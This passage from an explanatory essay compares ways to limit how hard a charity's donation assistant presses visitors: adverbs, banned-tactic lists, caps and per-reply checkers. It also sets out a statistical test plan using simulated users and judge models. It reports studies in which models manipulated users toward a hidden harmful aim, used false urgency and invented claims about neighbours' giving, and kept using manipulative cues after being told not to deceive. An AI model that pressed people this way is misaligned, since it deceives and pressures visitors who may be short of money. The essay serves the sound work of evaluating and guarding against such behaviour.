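The findings on drift are more reassuring. Over ten turns, GPT-4o and Llama made fewer attempts to persuade in later turns, because the conversation wandered off the subject or the model started agreeing with the user, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily increase the pressure. But the researchers counted attempts without rating their force, and the later attempts may have been more forceful. Their simulated users also didn't repeatedly refuse a request for money.

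### Four ways to write the limit

The charity could keep the adverb in its instruction, list forbidden tactics, set limits on things it can count, or have software check every reply before the visitor sees it. These limits address different failures. The table applies them to five invented replies to a hesitant visitor.

| Reply | "Persuade gently" | List of banned tactics | One request and 60 words at most | Check on each reply |
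|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You ought to give." | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it | Can catch it |
| A false claim that the appeal closes tonight | Unclear | Forbids it | Allows it | Can catch it if given the real date |
| A calm lie that most of the visitor's neighbours give | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it | Can catch it if given the facts |
| A polite fifth request for £10 | Unclear | Allows it | Forbids it | Can catch it if given the whole conversation |
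| 400 words of true and relevant reasons | Unclear | Allows it | Forbids it | Can catch it |

The adverb is the only written limit here that forbids bluntness, but it also has the most "unclear" entries. A list of banned tactics is more definite if it describes each tactic precisely enough to distinguish a false deadline from a true one, but it doesn't limit honest persistence.

The word cap is useful because it is simple enough for software to check exactly, and models often miss a requested length. Shorter messages also tend to persuade less. The charity can also have its website show a donation button once and tell the assistant never to ask for money. For models that act on a person's behalf, OpenAI similarly recommends a structured record of what the model may do, with entries such as a maximum cost and a latest time. A record for the shelter's assistant could contain a maximum number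 of requests, a maximum length, the forbidden tactics and the facts it may cite.

A check on each reply can enforce all the other limits, since it doesn't depend on the writing model following its instructions. If a reply fails, the software requests another, and after a few failures it sends a fixed text that the charity has approved. But the checker also makes mistakes. If 2% of replies contain a banned tactic and the checker catches 80% of them, 0.4% of all replies still reach a visitor with the tactic in them. If the checker also wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable replies, independently of one another, about 40% of ten-reply conversations will include at least one needless rewrite (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That is tolerable if the rewrite is quick, but it becomes a problem if the checker mainly rejects plain facts about homelessness because they are upsetting.

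### Labelling tactics on screen

Software can show the reader what is wrong with a manipulative reply instead of blocking it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that does this. A compulsory notice first warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. A tag under each suspect message then labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Opening the tag highlights the suspect words, names the tactic, and explains how it works and what hidden aim it might serve.

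In the main experiment, 488 people asked a model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and the model less ethical and less reliable.

This is a large effect, but the labels revealed the model's hidden aims as well as its tactics, and learning that an adviser has an ulterior motive could put people off by itself. The shelter's assistant openly asks for donations, so labels would reveal less. The comparison also didn't include an honest model. If a label made people discount a true and relevant appeal by the same amount, it would do the charity real harm, and Smith and colleagues caution that badly judged warnings can cause indiscriminate distrust.

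Twelve preliminary interviews shaped the design. People used the tags inside the conversation but mostly ignored a separate panel that listed every tactic, because it contained too much. When the manipulation was already obvious, they had little reason to open the labels. One person had felt pushed without knowing how, and the tags made it clearer. So labels may help most with subtle tactics, which are also the hardest for software to identify.

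A charity that can detect a false deadline in its own assistant's reply should not send that reply. Labels make more sense for someone who doesn't control the model, such as the maker of a web browser or a person setting up a relative's computer.

### Whether a ban on manipulation is enough

Perhaps the charity should drop "gently" and just forbid manipulation. Visitors can still say no to an honest argument, however forceful. Companies and legislators have chosen to regulate manipulation or harm instead of force, with good reason, because nobody has defined degrees of force. The charity might not lose much money either. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, instructing the model to use manipulative cues did not reliably increase persuasion.

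This argument is right that if the charity could have only one rule, it should be the ban. But the ban still permits a fifth polite request and 400 words of reasons, and a visitor looking for a bed for a brother may not want even one honest appeal for money. Honest persuasion can also be powerful, as the AI Security Institute's donation experiment showed. A charity may reasonably not want to press people who are short of money, or who will cancel their donation next month and resent having been asked.

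The ban also raises questions of degree. "The shelter is full tonight" may be a plain fact, but repeating it in every message is pressure, and someone has to decide when emphasizing a true deadline becomes false urgency. Models told not to deceive have still produced manipulative cues, so the charity would have to measure compliance with a ban, as it would with a grade.

Still, the objection shows that the charity needs only a ban that applies at every strength, a cap on requests and length, and a rough instruction about tone. A finer scale, such as five evenly spaced levels of persuasion, would be useful to a debating coach but would add little here.

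### A test plan for the assistant

The charity can test such limits before launch with simulated visitors. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a ready-made version of the test by Kowal and colleagues, uses separate models as the persuader, the simulated user, the judge of persuasion attempts and the judge of refusals. The charity could use the same setup but replace the judge of attempts with two judges, one for persuasive force and one for banned tactics.

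The assistant would get four versions of its instruction: "gently", "moderately", "as strongly as the rules allow", and one with no degree word, to show whether the degree words have any effect. Each version would face the same 300 situations, covering subjects such as costs, safety and the causes of homelessness. The visitor only asks a question in 75 of them, hesitates in 75, says no in 75, and asks the assistant to convince them in 75. That makes 1,200 conversations of ten turns each, or 12,000 replies. A further 300 "gentle" conversations would include the order to maximise sign-ups.

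Judges would compare replies to the same visitor at the same turn and pick the more forceful one, to check whether the replies follow the order of the instructed strengths. If they picked the "moderate" reply over the "gentle" one in 75% of 300 pairs, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Comparing replies from turns 1, 5 and 10 at the same instructed strength would show whether forcefulness drifts over the conversation.

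Ranking replies by force can't show whether even the gentlest are too forceful, so the charity also needs a reference message that its staff and some donors agree is as forceful as a "gentle" reply may be. Judges would compare the "gentle" replies with that message, and the charity would decide beforehand how many may be more forceful.

Banned tactics need a different standard, because the goal is none at any strength. If a share *p* of conversations contains a banned tactic, the chance of finding none in 300 independent conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

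$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A perfect result in 300 conversations is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. A charity with 10,000 conversations a month could have 100 bad ones. For other numbers of conversations, the limits are:

| Independent conversations with no violation | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
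| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 75 applies to each type of visitor, so the assistant could perform perfectly in all 300 conversations at one strength and still manipulate almost 4% of the people who say no, probably the group most at risk. The row for 30 shows why the charity has to count conversations, not replies. Thirty conversations of ten turns contain 300 replies, but these aren't independent trials because manipulative cues are likely to cluster within a conversation.

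The 1% also applies to only one strength at a time. To be 95% confident about all four versions together, the charity would have to allow for about 1.5% in each. The 1% also assumes that the judge detects every violation. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit for a single strength rises to about 1.2%, so people should read a sample of the conversations that passed, especially the forceful ones.

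If the charity requires a perfect score across 300 conversations, a model that manipulates in only one conversation in 1,000 would still fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26), and one that manipulates in one of every 200 would pass about 22% of the time. After a single violation, the charity could fix the cause and run a larger test with new situations. Rerunning the same 300 until there are no violations would prove very little.

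Any result holds only for the model version tested. Kowal and colleagues tested three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025, and the rate at which it tried to persuade on some criminal subjects differed by about 50 percentage points between releases. The charity would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, and should ask for advance notice of changes.
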